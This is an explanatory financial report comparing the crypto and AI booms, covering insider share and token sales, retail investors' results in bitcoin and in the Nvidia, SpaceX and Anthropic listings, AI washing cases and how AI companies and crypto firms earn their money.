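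### Do tokens reward promotion and shares reward results?

Insiders can generally sell tokens earlier than shares, though both booms have plenty of exceptions. In that respect, the common view that tokens reward early promotion while shares reward later results is roughly right.

Publicity can push a token's price up quickly, as when Worldcoin's token, WLD, jumped on news about a different company. But lock-ups reduce what insiders gain from a short burst of publicity. Worldcoin's insiders could not sell until four months after the record price, and a founder whose tokens are released over three years has to keep buyers interested for that long. Howell, Niessner and Yermack found that projects with stronger commitments did better, which also suggests that some founders used tokens to build something.

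Inflection and Character.AI are the clearest exceptions in AI, because their founders and investors got paid when large companies believed in the team, before the business had much revenue. Tender offers also let staff at OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares at prices based on expected profits. AI founders, too, have to promote their companies to investors at every funding round.

Still, Anthropic staff who kept their shares have so far done far better than those who sold in 2025. The company's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). That growth has not yet produced steady profits, though, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter before its founders sold shares.

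The type of buyer may matter more than whether the insider owns a token or a share. Microsoft, Google and the funds that buy private shares can examine a company's technology and accounts, and can afford to lose their investment. Token buyers include the public, who often know little about how much insiders hold or when they can sell.

Crypto founders who owned shares could sell them just as quickly once their companies went public. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, sold about $292 million of his shares on the day the company listed in April 2021, slightly more than each Anthropic founder sold in 2026. Coinbase was highly profitable that spring, but its profits depended on the crypto boom, and Armstrong sold well before the crash of 2022. Anthropic's founders have kept nearly 99% of their shares, so almost all of their wealth still depends on how the company does.

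## How did retail investors behave, and did they make money?

Most retail investors (private people investing their own money) bought crypto after its price had already risen, and by the end of 2022 most of them had lost money. Those who kept their crypto had large gains by October 2025. But anyone who bought bitcoin after January 2024 and kept it had a loss on 5 December 2026. Retail investors in AI seem to have done better, mainly because the easiest AI investment to buy was Nvidia, a very profitable company. People who chose small companies that promoted a link to AI, or AI-themed tokens, often did as badly as crypto buyers.

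### When people bought crypto

The broadest evidence on small crypto investors comes from Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. They tracked more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to mid-December 2022. When bitcoin's price rose, the number of people using the apps rose too, usually about two months later. Bitcoin's price predicted new users much better than share prices, the gold price or general economic uncertainty did.

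Rising prices probably attracted the users, but new users also push prices up. To separate the two effects, an earlier paper by Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (2022), looked at two events that moved the price for reasons other than new users: China's crackdown on bitcoin mining in 2021 and unrest in Kazakhstan, another mining centre, in early 2022. App use in other countries responded to the price both times. About 40% of the new users were men under 35.

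Almost three quarters of users downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000. Bitcoin first reached that price in December 2020, so these people had all joined in the two years before mid-December 2022, when the price was about $17,000. Any of them who had bought bitcoin on the day they downloaded the app and kept it had lost money by then.

Cornelli and colleagues also simulated people who bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they joined and every month after. The median investor would have put in $900 and lost $431. More than four fifths of users would have lost money, a higher share than if everyone had bought only once. The share is higher because someone who joined in the autumn of 2020, when bitcoin cost $11,000, would have made a profit on the first purchase but kept buying through 2021, when the price was often above $50,000. Losses were especially common in Brazil, India,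 Pakistan, Thailand and Turkey.

However, nobody knows what the app users bought. Some never invested, some sold at a profit before the crash, and some bought smaller tokens that did much worse than bitcoin. A person with three exchange apps probably counts as three users.

The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *The Dynamics and Demographics of U.S. Household Crypto-Asset Use* (2022) avoided the first of these problems by examining transfers from the bank's customers to crypto exchanges. Most of these customers made their first transfer while prices were spiking, which supports the main finding from the apps. The median customer sent less than a week's take-home pay in total, so a typical loss was painful but not ruinous. People on lower incomes tended to buy at higher prices.

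### Did large holders sell to small ones?

Small investors kept buying when the market crashed. After TerraUSD failed in May 2022, and again after FTX failed that November, Cornelli and colleagues found that wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings while wallets with less than one bitcoin increased theirs. They concluded that large investors had probably cashed out at the expense of small ones before the steepest part of the fall.

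This is weaker evidence than the finding about when people joined. The changes were small, at most about 2% of each group's holdings over several days. Wallets also don't correspond to individual people, because exchanges keep many customers' bitcoin together in very large wallets. Thousands of people withdrew their coins when FTX collapsed, and a customer who moved half a bitcoin from an exchange to a private wallet would have shifted holdings from large wallets to small ones without selling anything.

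Small investors also made money if they bought Bitcoin during a slump and held it. Bitcoin cost around $30,000 just after the TerraUSD collapse and about $17,000 after FTX failed, and it was worth more than either amount even after the crash of December 2026.

### The answer depends on the end date

The simulation ended within weeks of bitcoin's lowest price since 2020, close to the worst time to measure results. The table follows the median investor, who had $469 of bitcoin left, assuming they stopped buying in December 2022 and sold nothing. It compares them with someone who put $900 into bitcoin at the 2021 peak.

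| Date | Bitcoin price | Median investor's $900 | $900 invested at the $69,000 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2022 | about $17,000 | $469 | about $220 |
| 6 October 2025 | about $126,000 | about $3,500 | about $1,640 |
| 3 December 2026 | about $54,000 | about $1,500 | about $700 |
| 5 December 2026 | about $41,400 | about $1,140 | about $540 |

When bitcoin hit its record price in October 2025, everyone who had bought and held it was in profit. By 3 December 2026, before the steepest part of the crash, someone who had bought at the 2021 peak was down 22%. The median investor was still up about 27% on 5 December, though four years in a savings account would have earned a decent part of that gain without the worry.

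These results are for people who held throughout, and many surely didn't. The rise in 2024 and 2025 also attracted new buyers. By 5 December 2026, nearly everyone who had bought a US bitcoin exchange-traded fund and kept it was losing money, except some who bought in the first few weeks after the funds launched in January 2024.

Crypto may encourage people to chase prices more than shares do. *Are Cryptos Different?* (Kogan, Makarov and colleagues, 2024) studied customers of eToro, a trading platform that offers both. The same customers who tended to sell shares and gold after a price rise held on to their crypto. The researchers suggested that investors see a rising token price as a sign that more people will adopt the token, which makes an even higher price seem reasonable. Investors can compare a share price with company profits, so a rise can make the share look expensive.

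### Buying AI before the developers were listed

While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, retail investors bought the listed shares that seemed closest. Nvidia was the obvious choice. Its shares rose about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, so $1,000 invested at the start of 2023 became about $9,200 in two years. Vanda Research, a firm that tracks small investors' trades, estimated that individuals bought nearly $30 billion more of Nvidia's shares than they sold in 2024, more than for any other stock. They therefore invested much of their money after the price had more than tripled, and earned less than someone who bought at the start of 2023.

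Retail investors also bought Nvidia when it fell. On 27 January 2025 the shares lost 17% in a day, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far fewer chips. Vanda put net retail buying of Nvidia that day at $562 million, a record at the time. The shares were at new highs by the summer, so people who bought that day and held until then made money. This fits Kogan and colleagues' finding that small investors often trade against the latest price move in shares.

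Funds that aim to double Nvidia's return each day became popular with people who wanted larger gains than its shares could offer. The daily doubling can cause losses even when Nvidia's share price ends up where it started. If Nvidia falls 20% one day and rises 25% the next, $100 of its shares falls to $80 and then returns to $100. But $100 in the fund falls 40%, to $60, and then rises 50%, to $90. On the day of the DeepSeek fall, such a fund would have lost about a third of its value.

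Funds built around a fashionable theme are another popular choice. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023) found that specialised funds lost about 30%, adjusted for risk, over their first five years. Companies tended to launch these funds after the theme had become popular and its shares expensive. The study covers funds from before the AI boom, and some AI funds have done far better, mostly because of Nvidia. The findings are still a good reason not to treat a new AI fund as a safe way to invest in the boom.

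Investors could overpay even more for shares in private companies, and lose money even if those companies succeeded. Destiny Tech100, a fund that holds stakes in businesses such as SpaceX and OpenAI, began trading in New York in March 2024. Its holdings were worth a little under $5 a share, but within two weeks buyers had pushed its price to $105, or about $20 for each dollar of assets. The price had fallen more than 80% by that summer.

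Other retail favourites were real businesses with serious problems. Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, lost about 85% of its value between March and November 2024, partly because its auditor resigned.

No study has measured what share of AI investors made money, as Cornelli and colleagues did for crypto. Research on small investors in general suggests that the most exciting purchases usually do badly. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied customers of Robinhood, a US trading app popular with young investors. They found that the shares these customers bought most heavily each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 trading days.

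### The SpaceX and Anthropic listings

Two huge listings in 2026 gave retail investors a more direct way to invest in AI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI developer, xAI, in February and sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, described Anthropic's listing as individuals' first chance to invest in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. That is roughly right for the US, though two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January.

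A company going public normally sells most of the shares it offers to institutions such as pension funds. Reuters reported in March that SpaceX was considering reserving up to 30% for individuals. Anthropic considered up to 20% and eventually sold about 15% to retail investors, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai in *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That would be about 147 million shares, for which they paid $12.2 billion.

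A large retail share of an IPO can also benefit the seller. An analyst at PitchBook said that retail money was "less sensitive to price" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*), meaning that individuals are less likely than fund managers to refuse to buy when a company asks for a higher price.

Small investors had some advantages over professionals in getting Anthropic shares. About 1,200 institutions asked for shares and more than half received none, according to a Wallstreetcn article based on Bloomberg's reporting and reposted by the Chinese site CFi.CN. European funds did particularly badly. Every Robinhood customer who wanted shares got at least one, though that guaranteed minimum was worth only $83.

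| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Listing price | $135 | $83 |
| Net retail buying on the first day | $118m | about $50m to $60m |
| Total retail trading on the first day | $669m | $772m |
| Vanguard's self-directed investors who bought that day | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Median amount those buyers spent | about $2,150 | about $1,950 |
| Price during trading on 4 December 2026 | $131.29 | $114.44 |
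| Result for someone who bought at the listing price | −3% | +38% |

Retail investors traded more of Anthropic on its first day than of any other newly listed company since Vanda's records began in 2012, but many were selling. If total retail trading was $772 million and net buying was about $55 million, individuals bought roughly $410 million of shares and sold $360 million. Net buying was lower than for SpaceX, and lower than the $92 million for Coinbase in 2021. Investors raised some of the money to buy Anthropic by selling other AI shares, so the listing attracted less new retail money to AI than the headlines implied.

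A week before the listing, Vanda had forecast much more, $250 million of net retail buying, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO could draw record retail buying, Vanda Research says* (2026). The forecast relied partly on trading at Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where people could already bet on Anthropic's future share price using perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a price, never expire and don't give their holder any shares. Crypto traders' enthusiasm turned out to be a poor guide to what ordinary investors would do.

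According to Vanguard figures reported in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026), only about 22 in every 10,000 of the company's self-directed investors bought Anthropic on the first day. The median buyer put in 1.1% of their portfolio, but 2.2% of buyers put in more than half. Men made up 71% of the buyers, compared with 55% of all Vanguard's investors. Vanguard is best known for cheap index funds, so its customers are probably more cautious than most, and Robinhood's figures might be very different.

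### How the buyers stood in early December

By early December, investors who received Anthropic shares at $83 were doing well, but those who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had made much less. The shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November, so buyers at the opening price lost more than a quarter of their money in less than a week. The shares then rose for six days in a row and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The next morning they reached a record $124.17 and dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. At that price, investors who had bought at the opening price were up less than 3%.

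Many of the people with the largest gains couldn't easily cash them in yet, because some brokers penalize customers who quickly sell shares bought in a listing. Almazora reported that Fidelity bars customers who sell within 15 days from later listings, for six months the first time and permanently the third time. Robinhood has a similar penalty for sales within 30 days, while Schwab had no such rule for Anthropic.

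SpaceX's retail buyers did worse. By mid-June, an 18% fall over two days had left the average person who bought in the open market with a loss, according to Baystreet.ca's *SpaceX Stock’s 18% Slide Puts Most Investors Underwater*. In July the shares fell below the $135 listing price for the first time, leaving the British individuals who had invested £271 million in the listing with a loss (Young, 2026, *SpaceX slips below IPO price as UK investors' £271m bet turns sour*). The price was back at $137.92 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026), but fell more than 5% to $131.29 on 4 December, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ.

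Two weeks is too short to judge Anthropic, and the record of other big technology listings is discouraging. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, all except Arm were below their first-day closing price, and three lost more than half their value within a year. Someone who put $10,000 into each at the first-day close would have been about $10,000 behind an index fund six months later. Six companies are a small sample, but SpaceX was also 14% below its first-day close on the day Anthropic listed.

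Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December 2026. Funds that track the index will have to buy Anthropic shares, so people who never chose to invest in the company will own some too. Nasdaq had shortened the waiting time for new companies to join ahead of SpaceX's listing. Index funds never bought most crypto tokens, so savers who ignored the crypto boom mostly avoided its losses.

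### Companies that changed their names

Some companies attracted retail investors without building a product. In December 2017, near the top of an earlier crypto boom, a drinks company called Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would become Long Blockchain. It had only plans to look for a blockchain business, and it never operated one. Its shares almost quadrupled during the day and closed at nearly three times the previous day's price. Nasdaq delisted the company in 2018, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, cancelled the registration of its shares in 2021.

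Insiders gained most from the announcement. In July 2021 the SEC accused three men of insider trading. It said one of them bought 35,000 shares after a tip, sold them within two hours of the announcement and made more than $160,000.

Long Blockchain was an extreme case, but other companies' shares also tended to rise when they made announcements about blockchain. *I Am a Blockchain Too* (Cahill, Baur and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 700 such announcements and found that shares rose about 5% on the day, on average. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) separated companies with existing blockchain work from those with only vague plans. Shares in companies with vague plans jumped in the first week and lost the gain over the next month. The jump was bigger when bitcoin was rising.

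Something similar happened during the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) covers 95 companies that adopted internet-style names. Their shares gained 74% more than expected over the ten days around the name-change announcement, and companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as the rest.

The rush into ChatGPT-linked shares in early 2023 followed the same pattern. On 26 January BuzzFeed, a struggling media company, told staff that it would use OpenAI's technology to help make quizzes, and its shares more than doubled in a day. By April, when it closed its news division, the shares were trading below their price before the announcement. BigBear.ai, which mostly does data analysis for the US government and had nothing to do with ChatGPT, rose more than fivefold between the start of the year and early February. C3.ai more than doubled.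 It had earlier called itself C3 Energy and then C3 IoT, after the "internet of things", and took its AI name in 2019. Despite the name changes, it was a real software company with customers.

The closest AI equivalent to Long Blockchain came in April 2026, when the shoe company Allbirds, which had agreed to sell its shoe brand, announced that it would become an AI computing business called NewBird AI. Its shares rose more than fivefold in a day. Another small company, Algorhythm Holdings, had sold karaoke machines as The Singing Machine Company until 2024. In February 2026, shares in much larger trucking companies fell sharply after Algorhythm claimed that its AI software could greatly increase the freight a trucking business handles without extra staff.

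Several crypto companies dropped the word "blockchain" instead. Applied Blockchain, which ran data centres for bitcoin miners, became Applied Digital in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and Hive Blockchain became Hive Digital Technologies in 2023. Both had buildings, power and equipment that AI customers could use, so their name changes had a much stronger business basis than Long Blockchain's did.

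### Penalties for false AI claims

US regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". The SEC's first cases, in March 2024, involved two investment advisers that served ordinary people. Delphia said it used its clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, to make investment predictions, but it had never done so. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

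Larger cases have mostly involved professional investors. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed most of them by hand. Venture funds could have asked for a proper demonstration, which someone buying shares on a phone can't do.

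The penalties probably do little to protect retail investors. They apply to false statements, and BuzzFeed did plan to use OpenAI's technology. A true announcement can cause the same jump in share price and the same losses, and regulators don't punish companies when investors overreact to one.

### AI tokens

Tokens with an AI theme attracted money from both booms. Most were older projects that had nothing to do with OpenAI. For example, SingularityNET had sold its token in 2017 to fund a marketplace for AI services, and the token rose more than tenfold in the first weeks of 2023. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) compared AI tokens with a weighted mix of other tokens that had previously moved in a similar way. AI tokens gained 35% to 41% more than this mix in the two months after ChatGPT's release, and Google searches about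 AI helped predict their prices. The data didn't identify the buyers, so the new money may have come mostly from people who already owned crypto.

One example was ai16z, a token that appeared in October 2024. Its name was a joke about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. An AI program was supposed to manage an investment fund for the token's holders. At the start of January 2025 the tokens were worth about $2.5 billion in total. The project changed its name to ElizaOS that month at Andreessen Horowitz's request. By the end of the year the token had lost more than 90% of its value.

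An investor who believed in AI in March 2024 could have bought Nvidia shares or the token of Fetch.ai, a project building AI programs that trade with each other. Fetch.ai's token fell from more than $3 that month to about 20 cents at the end of 2025, while Nvidia's shares roughly doubled. AI kept growing, as both buyers expected, but only Nvidia's shareholders owned part of a company that was earning money from it.

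A newer kind of token tracks the price of a real share. In the summer of 2025 Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI's value, and OpenAI publicly warned that these were not shares in the company. Several crypto platforms later offered tokens tied to Anthropic's listing but, as with SpaceX's, couldn't get enough shares to meet demand. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO*, Binance Wallet promised its customers refunds and some free tokens. Customers who also had an ordinary brokerage account could buy the real shares that afternoon, but no longer at the listing price.

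## Where did the money come from, and who kept it?

In the crypto boom, early holders, exchanges and miners made most of their money from people who bought later. AI companies get their money from customers and from investors who cover their losses. Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, but for less than half of OpenAI's. Nvidia profited from both booms, and some bitcoin miners that struggled in 2022 now earn money from AI.

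### Why crypto profits depended on later buyers

Bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so a holder can get cash only by selling. Suppose a miner sells a new bitcoin to Ann for $10,000. Ann sells it to Ben for $60,000 near the 2021 peak, and Ben sells it to Cara for $17,000 after FTX fails. Ann has made $50,000 and Ben has lost $43,000. Cara has spent $17,000 and owns the coin. Together, the three have paid $10,000 more than they have received, which is the amount the miner got. That difference would be the same whatever prices they had charged each other, and exchange fees would make it larger.

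If Cara sells for $126,000 in October 2025, she makes $109,000, all of it from the next buyer. Bitcoin's defenders reply that gold also pays no income and has kept its value for thousands of years. That is a fair answer to the claim that bitcoin must eventually fall to zero, but gold investors also depend on later buyers for their profits. A company can also pay its shareholders out of what its customers spend.

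### Coinbase and the miners

Coinbase made a net profit of $3.6 billion in 2021, about 11 times its profit in 2020. Most of its $7.8 billion in revenue came from trading fees. Retail customers accounted for about a third of the trading on its exchange but paid around 95% of those fees. On average, they paid about 1.2% of the value of each trade, while institutions paid 0.03%.

These fees were small compared with what customers lost when the price fell. Someone who put $1,000 into bitcoin at the peak and sold in mid-December 2022 would have paid Coinbase about $15 in fees and lost roughly $750 on the price. Whoever sold them the bitcoin kept most of the money. Coinbase depended on people continuing to trade, and it lost $2.6 billion in 2022 when trading fell.

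Miners took a larger amount. In 2021 the bitcoin network issued 6.25 new coins about every ten minutes, or roughly 900 a day. At that year's average price of about $47,000, the new coins were worth around $15.5 billion, and miners also collected transaction fees. Ether miners earned a similar sum. Miners had to sell many of their coins to pay for electricity and machines, so a good part of the money buyers put in left the crypto market and went to power companies and hardware makers.

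Bitcoin miners earn much less now. The network halves the number of new coins it issues about every four years, most recently in April 2024, so miners receive about 450 a day. At the price on 5 December 2026, a year's supply would be worth $6.8 billion. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If that figure still holds, miners would earn about 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use, close to what many of them pay for the electricity alone. Miners with older machines or expensive power would have to switch off.

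### Tether earns interest on other people's dollars

Crypto profits generally come from later buyers. The main exception is Tether, which issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. Tether invests most of the dollars that customers pay for its tokens in US government debt and keeps the interest, so much of its income comes from American taxpayers. USDT holders could have earned that interest themselves if they had been able to buy the debt directly.

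Tether made a net operating profit of $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $4.5 billion in the first nine months, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒 (*Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元*, 2026). Tether had reported more than $10 billion for the same months of 2025, though the figures may not be comparable. It reported a profit of $1.04 billion for the first quarter of 2026, while the operating figures imply about $1.5 billion, so its overall profit probably includes changes in the value of its gold and bitcoin that operating profit leaves out.

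On 30 September 2026 Tether had $191.5 billion of assets and owed $183.5 billion, almost all of it to holders of its tokens. The $7.95 billion difference was its cushion against losses. Its assets included $8.37 billion of bitcoin, about 100,000 coins at that day's price. By 5 December those coins would have been worth about $4.1 billion. If nothing else had changed, that fall would have used up more than half the cushion.

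For years, Tether published only accountants' reports that each covered its reserves on a single date. Kharif (2026), in *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*, reported that Tether received its first full independent audit in August 2026.

### How much of AI's bill do customers pay?

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13.1 billion in 2025, but its costs rose by even more. Zitron (2026) published these figures from the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron is a fierce critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents.

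OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Including share-based staff pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The table uses this higher figure.

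| | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | $12.5bn | $8.8bn | 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | $20.9bn | 38% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | about $23.5bn | about $13.5bn | about 43% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6bn | over $12.6bn | over $8bn | 36% at most |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | $0.6bn | 97% |

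The figure for Anthropic's 2025 loss comes from Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, and the figures for its third-quarter costs come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on its operations in the first quarter of 2026, made $974 million in the second, and lost $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, in which Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss to two costs. It spent $5 billion on computing that it had to rent at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating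 profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's headline net losses are much larger, but most of them come from an accounting adjustment. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was the adjustment. Anthropic had raised some of its money by issuing notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in those nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the same effect accounts for $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss in 2025.

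The two companies' sales are also hard to compare because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners. Anthropic is probably still ahead, but by less than the figures of $17 billion and $10 billion suggest.

### Who pays the AI companies, and whom they pay

Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 by charging businesses for the amount of text or code its models processed, and the rest from subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they accounted for 74% of sales.

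Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This is strong evidence of demand, because companies rarely increase their spending that much on a product they have tried and don't find useful.

There are still reasons for caution. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it may have to cut them off. Price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some customers are start-ups that spend venture capital on AI models, so part of the reported customer revenue comes from investors.

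Much of the money goes to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers. Zitron found that OpenAI's expenses for Microsoft's services were $17.2 billion in 2025, about $4 billion more than its total revenue. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, well over half its costs.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, including at least $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $378 billion more is due between then and the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

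Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its listing, so it should be able to pay next year's bills. After that, it will need its revenue to keep growing fast or investors to keep supplying money.

OpenAI's equivalent figures are spending plans, so they don't compare directly with signed contracts. Its estimate for compute rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026), on a French technology site, gives a July figure of $750 billion by 2030. The estimates may cover different kinds of spending, but all are many times OpenAI's revenue.

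OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. The 2026 revenue forecast looks achievable, since OpenAI had earned roughly $22 billion by the end of September and needs $12 billion to $13 billion in the last quarter. To meet the 2027 forecast, revenue would have to grow slightly faster than in 2026, from a much larger base.

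### How many people use crypto and AI?

In the US Federal Reserve's annual survey of thousands of Americans, 12% of adults said they had held or used crypto in 2021, the year bitcoin peaked, but only 2% had used it to buy something or make a payment. In 2023 the shares were about 7% and 1%. The great majority of American owners were therefore holding crypto as an investment.

El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 and gave $30 of it to everyone who downloaded a government app. This tested whether people would pay with bitcoin if the state encouraged them. Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022) and found that most people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus, and that hardly anyone downloaded it in 2022. In early 2025, El Salvador stopped requiring shops to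 accept bitcoin.

Stablecoins have found more use. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that about $35 trillion of stablecoins changed hands in 2025, but that only about $390 billion, or 1%, went on real payments such as suppliers' bills, wages and money sent to relatives. The rest was mostly trading, automated transactions and companies moving tokens between their own accounts. Payments between businesses made up more than half of the $390 billion. For comparison, people and companies spent about $14 trillion on Visa cards in Visa's 2025 financial year.

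AI reached far more people than crypto did, and in less time. Sacra reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by August 2026, and that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that month. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about 17 times the share who had paid with crypto in 2021.

Most of these people use AI for free. About one in 20 of ChatGPT's weekly users had a paid subscription in mid-2025. Business spending is a better test than user numbers of whether AI is worth its price. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the total has probably grown a great deal since.

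### The best case for crypto

Crypto's defenders argue that surveys of Americans miss the people who need it most. People in countries with high inflation, controls on foreign currency or unreliable banks may lack the bank accounts, trusted currency and phone payments available to Americans.

Prices in Argentina rose by 211% in 2023, so savings held in cash pesos lost about two thirds of their purchasing power that year, while savings held in a dollar stablecoin lost only a few per cent. Fortune reported that millions of people in Argentina and Nigeria had begun buying USDT as a way to hold dollars, and that start-ups in developing countries used it as a convenient currency. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, says that more than 700 million people use the token, according to InternetUA's *Tether отримала $1,5 млрд прибутку за ІІІ квартал* (2026). That is the company's own figure, and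 it may count people with several accounts more than once.

Crypto can also make it cheaper to send money abroad. The World Bank put the average cost of sending $200 to another country at about 6.5% in 2025, or $13. Sending a stablecoin often costs less than a dollar, though the recipient may have to pay to turn it into local cash. Defenders also say crypto helps people who can't rely on banks for political reasons. In 2020 the Feminist Coalition, a Nigerian group that supported protesters against police violence, turned to bitcoin donations after it lost access to its bank account.

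These benefits are real, and the figure of 2% of Americans does understate them. But most of them come from stablecoins, whose users don't need any token to rise in price. A saver in Buenos Aires would have been just as well off if bitcoin had never passed $20,000. Speculation helped pay for the exchanges and apps that such savers now rely on, as defenders can point out, but that doesn't mean the people who bought at the peak got good value.

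Stablecoins also lack some of the independence that bitcoin's supporters value. After the Binance hack in October 2026, Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion of tokens. The freeze helped the victims, but it showed that Tether can block its users' money, much as a bank can.

### Why Nvidia profited from both booms

Suppliers do well in a boom because their customers pay them before knowing whether the investment will make money. A miner who bought a $1,500 graphics card in 2021 might earn back the money or lose most of it, depending on the price of ether. Nvidia kept its share of the $1,500 either way. An AI company likewise pays for its computing long before it knows whether its model will make a profit. Nvidia also sells to competing AI companies, so it doesn't have to guess which will succeed.

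Nvidia's first large windfall from crypto came in 2017, when ether miners bought graphics cards made for gamers. Its sales of gaming chips soared, and investors could not tell how much of the growth would last. When mining demand collapsed in 2018, Nvidia was left with unsold cards, and its shares fell 19% in one day that November. In May 2022 the SEC fined the company $5.5 million for failing to disclose, in two quarterly reports for its 2018 financial year, that mining was a significant part of the growth in gaming sales. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the fine was tiny for a company of its size.

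Nvidia tried to keep miners and gamers apart in the next boom. In 2021 it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine ether and sold a separate line of chips for miners. That line brought in about $550 million in the financial year ending January 2022, or 2% of total revenue. Mining brought in more than that, because many miners kept buying gaming cards, but nobody knows how much more. Gaming revenue then fell by half in the year to October 2022, as ether mining ended and demand for computers weakened after the pandemic.

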